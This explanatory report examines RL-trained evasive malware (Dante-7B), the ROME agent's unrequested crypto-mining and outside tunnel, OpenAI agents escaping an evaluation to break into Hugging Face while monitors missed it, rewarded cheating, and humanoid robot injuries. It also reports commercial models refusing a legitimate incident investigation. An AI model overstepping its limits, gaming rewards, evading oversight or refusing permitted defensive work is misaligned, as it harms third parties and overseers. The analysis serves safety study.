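The people best able to repeat the project are therefore security specialists with an interest in machine learning. Most of them can already write or buy a loader that evades detection. RL would save them time, which is valuable to a criminal business, but it would not give them a new ability. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the group skilled enough to use a published method but not to invent it, seems fairly small here.

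The abstract for the Black Hat security conference talk *Training Specialist Models* (2025) makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept, that large AI companies train for mathematics and programming contests and restrict security work, leaving niche tasks like writing evasive malware to "smaller teams and independent researchers". Small criminal teams could take up these tasks too.

### Releasing the weights

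Outflank released Dante-7B's weights and a demonstration program, but Avery said he did not plan to release the training code, which would stay useful to attackers for longer. The weights were trained against Microsoft's software as it was in 2025, and Microsoft can download them too, generate thousands of loaders and teach its software to recognise them. An attacker with the training code could respond by training again for about another $1,100, and could aim the next model at a different product. Releasing the weights still helps people who could never have run the training, and who have the fewest alternatives.

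Withholding the code probably delayed others less than it might seem, because Avery explained the approach well enough for a specialist to rebuild it.

The case for the release is that testers need such tools. If red teams can't produce malware as good as the criminals', a company learns little from hiring them, and Avery expects that automation may become necessary to keep up with better detection. Restrictions on commercial models also hinder legitimate security work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while it was investigating a break-in. The models misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Microsoft, signed a letter asking policymakers not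 to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

These are good arguments for giving testers a model like Dante-7B, but weaker ones for releasing it to everyone. Outflank could have kept most of the benefit by offering it only to security vendors and to customers whose identity it had checked, though small firms and academics would have gone without it. Outflank also had a commercial reason to attract attention, and its account of the research ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its products.

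No public report appears to link Dante-7B to a real attack. Avery compared it with general models from the first half of 2025, and that comparison is already dated. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot now offers Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot says outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories. A criminal choosing a free model today has much better options than Avery had, so the marginal risk from Dante-7B is probably small and shrinking. The same training would also be more effective on a better starting model.

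### Replies from defenders

Microsoft appears not to have replied publicly to the demonstration. In *AI as tradecraft* (2026), it wrote more generally that attackers mostly use language models to write text, code and media faster, while people still choose the targets and decide what to deploy. It had seen early experiments with AI agents, but not at scale.

Other security companies were fairly calm. xorlab accepted that the malware works at least some of the time, but pointed out that success drops quickly when it has to evade several tools. If two products each missed 8% of these programs independently, only 0.64% would get past both. The true figure could be higher, because real products share some of their methods. It could also be lower, because Avery trained against only one product and his model may do worse than 8% against a second. Smith, who works for the antivirus maker Gridinsoft,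 observed that Microsoft's product still stopped most of the malware, though he suggested, without giving a calculation, that further training might raise the rate to 20–30%. Mott thought an 8% success rate was hardly the "plug-and-play performance" that unskilled attackers would expect.

Defenders can run the training loop too, and the large vendors have far more data for it. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, which announced a security model in July 2026, calls cybersecurity "a live reinforcement learning loop" in which defenders investigate threats, fix weaknesses and learn from the outcome. Microsoft says it sees more than 100 trillion security signals a day. An attacker with eight rented chips can't match that much data but only has to find one gap, while Microsoft has to protect all its customers without overwhelming them with false alarms. Neither Avery's test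 nor Microsoft's announcement shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from RL.

### What criminals use instead

No criminal group is publicly known to have trained its own model with RL. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows criminals using models that others trained, often commercial ones.

Criminals have several ways of getting AI models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market at the end of 2025 dominated by sellers of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) rather than by "genuine independent models". According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Trend Micro's explanation is that jailbreaks let criminals benefit from commercial providers' investment. Rapid7 also lists stolen accounts and open-weight models, and found that some sellers were repackaging public models at inflated prices. Claims to have built a special criminal model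 deserve particular suspicion. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes sellers who passed off jailbroken public models as a custom-made toolkit.

Someone who wants a private model without safeguards doesn't need to train one either. According to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, thousands of open-weight models with their refusals already removed are free to download, while GhostGPT, a criminal service, costs $50 a week.

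According to an earlier Trend Micro assessment, covered in PYMNTS's *Criminals’ Adoption of AI Remains Cautious, Report Finds*, the expense and technical difficulty of training their own models deterred most criminals. Avery's costs show that expense is no longer much of an obstacle for a small model, but training one is still difficult. The more basic problem is that a criminal still has little reason to spend three months on a model when a subscription will do.

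Records from attackers' own computers support this. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs, collected by the security group Cisco Talos, of prompts that attackers had typed into ordinary products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, had predicted the opposite in May 2025. He told Axios that a coming criminal AI attack would probably use "some model that's somewhere out there that's less controlled", because the leading companies were good at blocking malicious requests (*Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2025).

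The closest real case to Avery's project is a malware laboratory that the security company Sophos uncovered in 2026. Its operator also built, tested and refined programs in a loop to get past security products, but used commercial tools and did not train a model. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated several others that handled testing and documentation. A person still reviewed the work at each turn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. The test results changed only the code and the next instruction, not the model's parameters as in RL, so the process required no GPUs or knowledge of machine learning. If a general model can improve its work by reading test results, an attacker may get much of the benefit of RL without any training.

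Malware that consults AI while it runs follows the same pattern. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, has four commercial models vote on which step to take next from a short menu, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). The small networks in the CybORG contest learned through RL to choose from a menu of actions, but CLOSEDQUORUM's developer used existing models instead. The copy that Talos found had dummy account keys, so nobody has seen it work against a real target.

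It is also unclear how much AI of any kind has helped attackers. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached computers in real use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of data from the criminal underground, found that AI was not widely lowering the skill needed for criminal programming, partly because beginners already rely on old, ready-made scripts. Criminals had widely adopted AI coding tools in 2026, but only those already skilled used them effectively.

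The best evidence that open models have made matters worse comes from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. The Straits Times' *AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks* reports that cases of hackers hiding malware instructions on blockchains rose from about two to 11 a day after powerful Chinese open models appeared in mid-2025. Chainalysis blames the models, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. State-backed groups account for most of the activity, and they had other reasons to use blockchains, such as trouble paying for ordinary servers. Chainalysis also could not tell how many attacks succeeded. Even if Chainalysis is right about the cause, the hackers were using models that others had trained.

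Attackers are willing to train models when it suits them. Microsoft reports that some have trained generative adversarial networks on lists of real website addresses to invent convincing fakes. One network produces candidates and a second classifies them as real or fake. This isn't RL, but it is similar to training a malware writer against a detector.

The absence of a known RL case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators find attackers who use commercial services partly because those services keep records, and Talos finds AI-linked malware by looking for traces such as embedded prompts and the addresses of AI providers. A loader written by a private model need not contain any of these. GPU rental companies have no particular reason to inspect a small training job, and malware that evades detection is less likely to end up in a researcher's collection. A few skilled groups could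 be doing what Avery did unnoticed. If many were selling the results, though, some of their customers would probably have been caught by now.

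## ROME and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Unlike Dante-7B, which did what its developer wanted, agents in two other recent cases did things that nobody had asked for. ROME, a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency on the team's training servers and opened a connection to an outside address. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating, not training, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident also affected four other services. The ROME team published its model and training system, while OpenAI kept its models and training system secret, so the two cases allow a rough comparison of accidents in open and closed settings.

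### ROME and its training system

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built ROME from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The team first trained it to predict about 800 billion tokens of code, text and recorded agent work, and then to copy about a million worked examples. For the RL stage, they selected roughly 2,000 programming tasks from about 60,000 and rewarded the model only when its work passed all of a task's tests. Altogether, the team used more than a million trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent attempting a task.

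The training system has three parts. ROLL runs the learning algorithm, ROCK creates and manages the sandboxes, and iFlow CLI is the harness that gives the model its tools. ROCK uses `reset` and `step` commands like Gym's and can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

ROME fixed 57.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.3% for a Qwen coding model of the same size and 65.2% for one with 480 billion parameters. Microsoft later published a recipe for a 9-billion-parameter model that came within one point of ROME's score, so a much smaller group could now train an agent about as good as ROME, at least on this test.

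The original was a large project, though not because of its computing bill. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which for the first stage gives:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

If each chip sustains 300 trillion operations a second, this takes about 13,000 GPU-hours, or $27,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The estimate leaves out the two later stages, the larger models that generated much of the training data, and the staff (the paper credits about 90 people).

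### What the firewall caught

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team had seen no warning in its training curves, which is unsurprising because the reward depended only on whether the code passed its tests.

The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. An intruder was plausible because Trend Micro had described criminals hijacking Alibaba Cloud servers for mining in 2021. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. The task instructions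 did not call for mining or an outside connection, and the tasks required neither.

The mining took GPUs away from training and increased costs. The connection was potentially more serious, because that kind of connection can give an outsider remote access to a server. *Let It Flow* does not report any outside victims.

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It sorted the problems in its logs into unsafe actions, breaches of limits that people had set, and dishonesty about what the agent had done. It then hid traps in ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task nudges the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced model answers that avoid the traps, for both supervised training and RL. The paper describes ROCK as limiting each sandbox's network access, but it is unclear whether those limits were in force when the firewall raised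 the alarm.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The paper attributes the behaviour to "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL. This explanation combines two claims, that the agent was responsible for the behaviour and that RL caused it.

The evidence for the first is fairly good, because an intruder would have had to be active repeatedly at the same times the agent was running code. However, the agent worked with public code and software packages, and it could have run something with a hidden miner, which would fit the timing equally well. The logs would then also show the agent starting the step that led to the traffic. The team could probably tell the difference, but readers can't because the team did not publish the commands.

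The second claim is weaker, because mining earned no reward. RL can still strengthen a useless action by chance. ROME's algorithm gives every step in a successful attempt some credit, discounted by its distance from the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, a useless step five steps before the end gets 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the last step's credit. But the same step will also appear in failed attempts, where the algorithm makes it less probable. Mining can therefore become more probable by chance in a particular run, but the reward doesn't consistently favor it.

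The paper doesn't compare the number of violations on the same tasks before and after RL, which would directly test whether RL caused the behavior. The behavior could have come from an earlier stage, since the model had already been trained on a huge number of recorded sessions by other models. The paper also doesn't give the number of incidents or test whether the new safety data reduced them.

Some readers drew conclusions that went well beyond the paper. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes a financial motive to the model. The paper quotes no such reasoning and gives no sign that the agent could have spent the money. An entry in a public incident database, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is not independent confirmation. Its summary is machine-written,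 and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident begins with an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which lets investigators find root causes. By that standard, the ROME paper is a useful first report by the people involved, but not an investigation. They deserve some credit for including the episode in a paper meant to promote their system.

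### Delayed detection at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a cyber evaluation, but let it continue |
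| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI begins repairs to an internal service |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

The alert that started the investigation came eight days after the break-in began and 22 days after the alert in June. On 17 July, before it knew that the attacker was its own software, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

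OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest RL runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The people leading the response in early July also did not realise how important their colleagues' observations in May were. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident the designers had not studied.

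The break-in happened during an evaluation, but RL probably contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. In at least one case the agent received a high reward for it, so training reinforced the behaviour. This evidence is stronger than the ROME paper's because OpenAI measured how often the cheating occurred over the course of training, but there was no comparison run without the faulty rewards.

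OpenAI also let three outside investigators examine the behaviour, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Few university groups could afford a similar investigation, which used about $400,000 of free computing credit, more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1.

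Even so, the outside review produced a different explanation of the incident. OpenAI describes attempts to look up the test's answers as a primary driver. METR, which had over a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. If explanations can differ even with that much evidence, a few paragraphs in the ROME paper can't settle why that agent mined cryptocurrency.

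### Paused training and the cost of monitoring

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible, along with models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said that the largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller runs continued. The company mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. It later said that the pause did not halt all research. The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, so some of the delay might have happened without the incident.

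OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

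The increase for a whole training run is smaller, because updating the model also takes computing power:

extra cost = 20% × share of the cost spent on inference

*Let It Flow* cites earlier studies in which generating and carrying out the attempts made up about 70% of the cost of RL. Monitoring would then add about 14%, or $154 on the $1,100 RL run for Dante-7B. OpenAI's percentage may not hold for small models, and a small team would still need a monitor good enough to detect trouble. But a lack of computing power probably wouldn't stop such a team from monitoring its agents.

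Staffing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. The most serious alerts go out at any hour, and OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, but Avery built Dante-7B on his own.

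A small team can avoid part of this problem by accepting more false alarms. If a program stops a $9 training run whenever the agent attempts a forbidden connection, the team loses a few dollars and some time. OpenAI loses far more when it halts a large run, which gives its staff a reason to hesitate. In June they let the evaluation continue. The automatic rule won't catch everything, but it works even when no one is awake to monitor the run.

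### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the alarm came from its security system, which uses a language model to sort through warning signs. The company then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried to use for its analysis of the break-in blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen passwords and keys in the records never left its systems. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days. OpenAI (2026) confirms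 that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the break-in with the help of open models when OpenAI got in touch.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Delangue has a commercial interest in this, since his company hosts open models, but the incident supports his argument because the attacking agents ran without the usual safeguards, while the safeguards on commercial models hindered the victim.

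This case is a weaker argument for unrestricted release. Commercial providers could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advises choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an attack, because there may be no time to arrange access during one. A small company might lack the hardware for this. The benefit here also came from access to a trained model, not to RL tools.

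### Capability or oversight

One interpretation of the two accidents is that the risk of an accident rises with an agent's capability. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. A weak agent could not have done this, however poorly supervised. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that these cases involved agents from major developers. If so, wide access to weaker tools matters much less than what happens inside a few laboratories.

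The list is poor evidence that small groups have fewer accidents, though. METR compiled it for a report on the risks of the most advanced models, and large developers have more users and better monitoring. A student whose agent misbehaves may not notice, and is unlikely to report it.

ROME also counts against this reading, because it went far outside its tasks despite being a modest model even in 2025. It averaged 37.6% on six programming and command-line tests, compared with 48.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model. Capability seems to have affected how much damage an agent did more than whether it overstepped. Any reassurance this reading offers is also temporary, because OpenAI expects open models to match its agents' capabilities soon.

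The competing explanation puts more weight on oversight. Small groups lack the firewalls, monitoring and staff that caught these cases, so similar accidents among them would last longer or go unnoticed. ROME illustrates this better than the OpenAI incident because the firewall provided the first warning, and the team needed people who could compare security records with training logs. Someone renting two GPUs might just think the run was slow. However, the firewall was a managed cloud service, which small customers can also buy if they realize they need it.

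OpenAI's experience counts against the oversight explanation, because the company had the staff and the monitors and still missed the break-in for over a week. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly had no purpose-built system for watching its agent tests live. In some runs the agents went beyond their instructions, although they did not escape the sandbox. Large organisations evidently don't always watch the runs that need it, so a small group that cuts off the network and watches a single run may be safer than a laboratory with thousands of agents and an unmonitored evaluation.

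Small groups also have less to lose in an accident like ROME's. An agent that spends a week mining on two rented cards at $1 an hour each wastes $336, while a single hour of mining on the 512 chips that DeepSeek used would waste $1,024. But these figures cover only the developer's own losses. An agent that breaks into somebody else's system can do harm that far exceeds the cost of the GPUs it ran on, and a more capable open model would increase that danger from small groups.

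Openness makes some accidents harder to correct. The ROME team can't recall a published model if someone finds a new fault in it, whereas OpenAI could lock away the weights of its research model and stop every run that used them. But the ROME team's free software gives newcomers ready-made sandboxes and network controls, and its paper explains why they need them. OpenAI's account is much more detailed, but the company acknowledged its role only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and outsiders can't run the model to check the explanation. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the model and examine the training data after the worst incidents.

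Neither accident resulted from wider access to RL tools. Both developers could build their own training systems and had far more people than the groups that free tools were supposed to help. This is some evidence against the claim that more users will mean more accidents, but two incidents that large organisations chose to describe can't establish the rate among everyone else. Neither case tested the riskier combination of a model as capable as OpenAI's and a group that leaves it running overnight with internet access and nobody to receive an alert.

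## Humanoid robots and the injuries they have caused

Humanoid robots can hurt people directly, unlike ROME and OpenAI's agents, which did their damage in software. Since late 2025, robots made by the Chinese company Unitree have bloodied a man's nose, hit several children and caused a five-year-old girl to lose four teeth. Unitree uses RL to teach its robots to move, and anyone can download similar training software for free. Whether wider access to RL contributed to these injuries depends on who trained the policies and why the robots hit people.

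### How a robot learns to walk

A robot that learned to walk on a real floor would probably break long before it succeeded, so engineers train its control policy in simulation. In 2021 NVIDIA released Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both the physics and the learning on one graphics processor. Older simulators calculated the physics on the main processor and lost a lot of time copying the results to the graphics processor. Isaac Gym and its successor, Isaac Lab, can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once, all running the same policy. Researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA used this method in 2021 to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

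If 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps between updates, at 50 steps per simulated second, each robot runs for about half a second per update. The algorithm receives 98,304 steps in total, or about 33 minutes of experience. After 1,500 updates, it has received about 34 days of experience.

At each step the policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and the walking speed the user has asked for. It returns a target angle for each joint, and a simple formula turns the target into a turning force, or torque:

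torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp is the stiffness of the joint, and Kd is the damping, which resists fast movement. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a target angle 0.9 radians (52°) from the actual one calls for a torque of 90 newton-metres. According to a university equipment listing, XJTLU's *宇树G1教育机器人*, this is the most that the knee of Unitree's G1 robot can produce. At the end of a 30-centimetre shin, that torque gives a push of 300 newtons, nearly the weight of the whole 35-kilogram robot, so one abrupt change of target is enough to cause a hard kick.

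The reward is a weighted sum of several terms:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures something about the robot's movement, and each w is the weight given to that measurement. The table gives invented values for one step of a robot that should be walking at 1 metre per second but is moving at only 0.8.

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the requested speed (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 1.0 | +0.85 |
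| Still upright | 1 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Tilt of the body | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Jerkiness of the commands | 12 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | +0.83 |

Finding good weights takes trial and error. The robot shakes if the penalty for jerkiness is too small, and may learn to stand still if the penalty is too large.

A policy trained in only one simulated world tends to rely on details that differ in the real one, such as the exact grip of the floor. Engineers therefore give each copy of the simulated robot a slightly different body and floor. *open questions*, an anonymous set of developer notes, lists the default ranges in MuJoCo Playground, a free training package. Floor friction varies between 0.4 and 1.0, the mass of each body part by up to 10% either way, and the mass of the torso by up to another kilogram. A policy that can walk in all these worlds is more likely to walk in the real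 one, although the notes list it as unconfirmed whether these ranges suit a real G1.

Before the policy runs on a real robot, engineers often test it in a second simulator with different physics. They then hang the robot from a hoist, start the policy and lower the feet to the floor, while someone stands ready to press the emergency stop. Randomly varying the simulation protects only against differences that the engineers thought to include. If every simulated robot stood on a floor, the policy was not trained for hanging in the air.

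### A reward for getting up

Many walking policies also get no practice at lying on the ground, because the simulator resets a robot as soon as it falls. Getting up takes extra training with a different reward. Suppose an attempt lasts 10 seconds, or 500 steps. The robot earns 1 point for every step on which it is standing and pays a small charge for energy. It could get up in either of two ways:

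| | Careful | Thrashing |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stand up | 4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Points for standing | 300 | 425 |
| Charge for energy | −20 | −60 |
| Charge for hitting a bystander | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | 365 |

RL will favour thrashing. A 1,000-point penalty for hitting someone changes nothing if the simulator contains no people, because no robot ever incurs it. The designer could add simulated bystanders, or could penalise fast-moving hands and feet, which works without them. If thrashing lost 100 points for limb speed, its total would drop to 265 and the careful method would score higher. The robot would then spend another 2.5 seconds on the floor, which might make it lose a robot fight but would hardly matter in a shopping centre.

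An ordinary program can also help by setting the stiffness Kp to zero when the robot tilts past some angle, leaving only the damping, so that the joints go limp. The robot lands harder and may damage itself, but it doesn't kick.

RL can also produce gentler recoveries. *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (Lindahl, 2025) describes BFM-Zero, a policy that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta trained with RL. One of them, Tonghe Zhang, said the team had seen other humanoids "panic and flail violently" as they fell, and wanted to change this. Their robot ran a few steps and regained its balance when a colleague pushed it, and when it fell, it stood up smoothly without endangering anyone. The account comes from the university and includes no measurements of force or limb speed, but it is reasonable evidence that flailing depends on how engineers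 train a policy and is not inevitable with RL.

### What became cheap

The robot prices below come from New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, Crowe's *Unitree shares down 53% from IPO debut* (2026), and Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Unitree H1 (1.8 metres, 47 kg) | about $90,000 in 2025 |
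| Unitree G1 (1.3 metres, 35 kg) | $13,500 in September 2026 |
| Unitree R1, its cheapest humanoid | from 29,900 yuan, or about $4,450 |
| SO-101 arm, for use with LeRobot | about €114 in parts in 2025 |
| Isaac Lab, LeRobot and Unitree's training code | free |

LeRobot is a free library from Hugging Face for teaching robots. Its users typically build two small arms, move one by hand while the other copies it, and record the result with a camera. The library then trains a policy to imitate the recordings. It also supports reinforcement learning, but most beginners start with imitation. The arms use hobby motors, so a bad policy is more likely to knock something over than to injure anyone.

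Students can now train a G1 to walk. Unitree publishes code for doing so in NVIDIA's simulators, and renting a graphics processor for a few hours costs a few dollars. A student team at CMU's Robotics Institute reports on its page *System Implementation* that it trained the G1's legs with RL in Isaac Gym and used a conventional planner to control the arms. ML6, an AI consultancy, used Holosoma, a free framework from Amazon that includes a recipe for quickly training a G1 to walk. *First Deployable Dynamic-CoM* addresses the harder task of balancing on one leg. Its policy succeeded on 86 of 90 movements not used in training and also worked on a real G1. The developers based the reward on studies of human posture, aiming to prevent falls rather than recover from them, and released everything needed to repeat the work.

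Most people who own a G1 don't need to train anything. According to Unitree's share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the robots come with the company's own motion model. The prospectus defines "secondary development" as using a robot's programming interfaces or underlying framework to extend or customise it. The term covers both a student who retrains the robot's leg movements and a showman who reorders existing dance moves, so a report that somebody modified a robot doesn't establish that they used RL. The anonymous developer notes record no public account of anyone replacing the standard policy on the G1's own motion computer. Researchers usually switch off Unitree's controller and send commands to the motors from another computer.

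Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. In May 2026 it opened a shop in central Beijing where, according to the Beijing government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026), customers can see a G1 and order one.

### Two robots on hoists

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a robot, apparently an H1, hanging by its head from a stand. The robot suddenly swings its arms and legs, narrowly missing two people working beside it. The usual explanation is that the tether disturbed the robot's sense of balance, so the controller reacted as though the robot was falling and made ever larger corrections. New Atlas traced this theory to a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs and had no confirmation from Unitree. It also suggested that the people nearby might have run a program that went wrong. *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, Knutsson's later article for Fox News, attributed the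 theory to unnamed "engineers and robotics experts".

The theory is plausible, since a controller trained only on robots standing on floors could easily react badly to a pull on the head, but so could one designed without RL. Nobody has established whether the policy was Unitree's or someone else's. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, another machine-written database entry, reports that the robot "attacked" an engineer, which the video cannot show.

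A similar accident in July 2025 is better understood because the robot's owner explained it. REK, a company that stages robot fights, was testing an H1 hanging from a small crane when the robot thrashed until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, quotes REK's Cix Liv as saying, "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* lists damaged equipment but no injuries.

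Here the user chose the policy and ran it in conditions it was not made for. Liv did not say who trained it or how, but full-body policies for humanoids usually come from RL, so RL was probably part of the cause. Some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, and nobody has independently verified the video. If Liv's account is right, this is the kind of accident to expect from wider access, in which a small company runs a powerful policy without a check that a more experienced team might have made. A few lines of code could keep the policy from starting until sensors detect weight on the feet.

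### The man with the bloody nose

In February 2026 a G1 lost its balance during a performance in China. A man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck the man in the nose, which bled heavily.

The claim that RL was responsible comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, another maker of humanoids. In *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, Landymore quotes Chen as writing that Unitree's robot was "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen may well know how companies train such robots, but he has a commercial interest in criticising a competitor and gave no evidence that he had seen Unitree's reward function. Landymore found him persuasive because other videos show G1s often, though not always, thrashing after a fall. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In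 Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports another case, at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, in which a robot fell and began kicking close to the performers.

The thrashing recurs in these videos, but they don't show its cause. The robot may have learned a violent way of getting up, as in the example above. It may equally have kept running a walking or dancing policy on the ground, where that policy was never trained to operate. RL would be involved either way, but the fix would be a reward for gentler movement in the first case and a rule that switches the policy off after a fall in the second. The controller was probably Unitree's, since this was a show and not a research test, but no report confirms it.

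Somebody could test Chen's explanation fairly easily by pushing over a G1 a hundred times in an empty room, recording which policy was active and measuring how fast its hands and feet moved. Finding out what Unitree rewarded in training would be harder, because the company's public training code may not match the software it installs on its products.

### Performances near children

The most serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 and reached the news in August 2026. A kindergarten class was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, when a robot moved forward and kicked a girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei* reports that a staff member was controlling the robot with a remote. The museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance and giving the wrong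 command.

The museum's contractor, Anda, confirmed that the robot was a Unitree model. Local officials told reporters that the staff had been rehearsing a show not yet open to the public, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). When a reporter asked whether Anda had modified the robot, the company replied only that it provided operating services. It later reached a settlement with the family.

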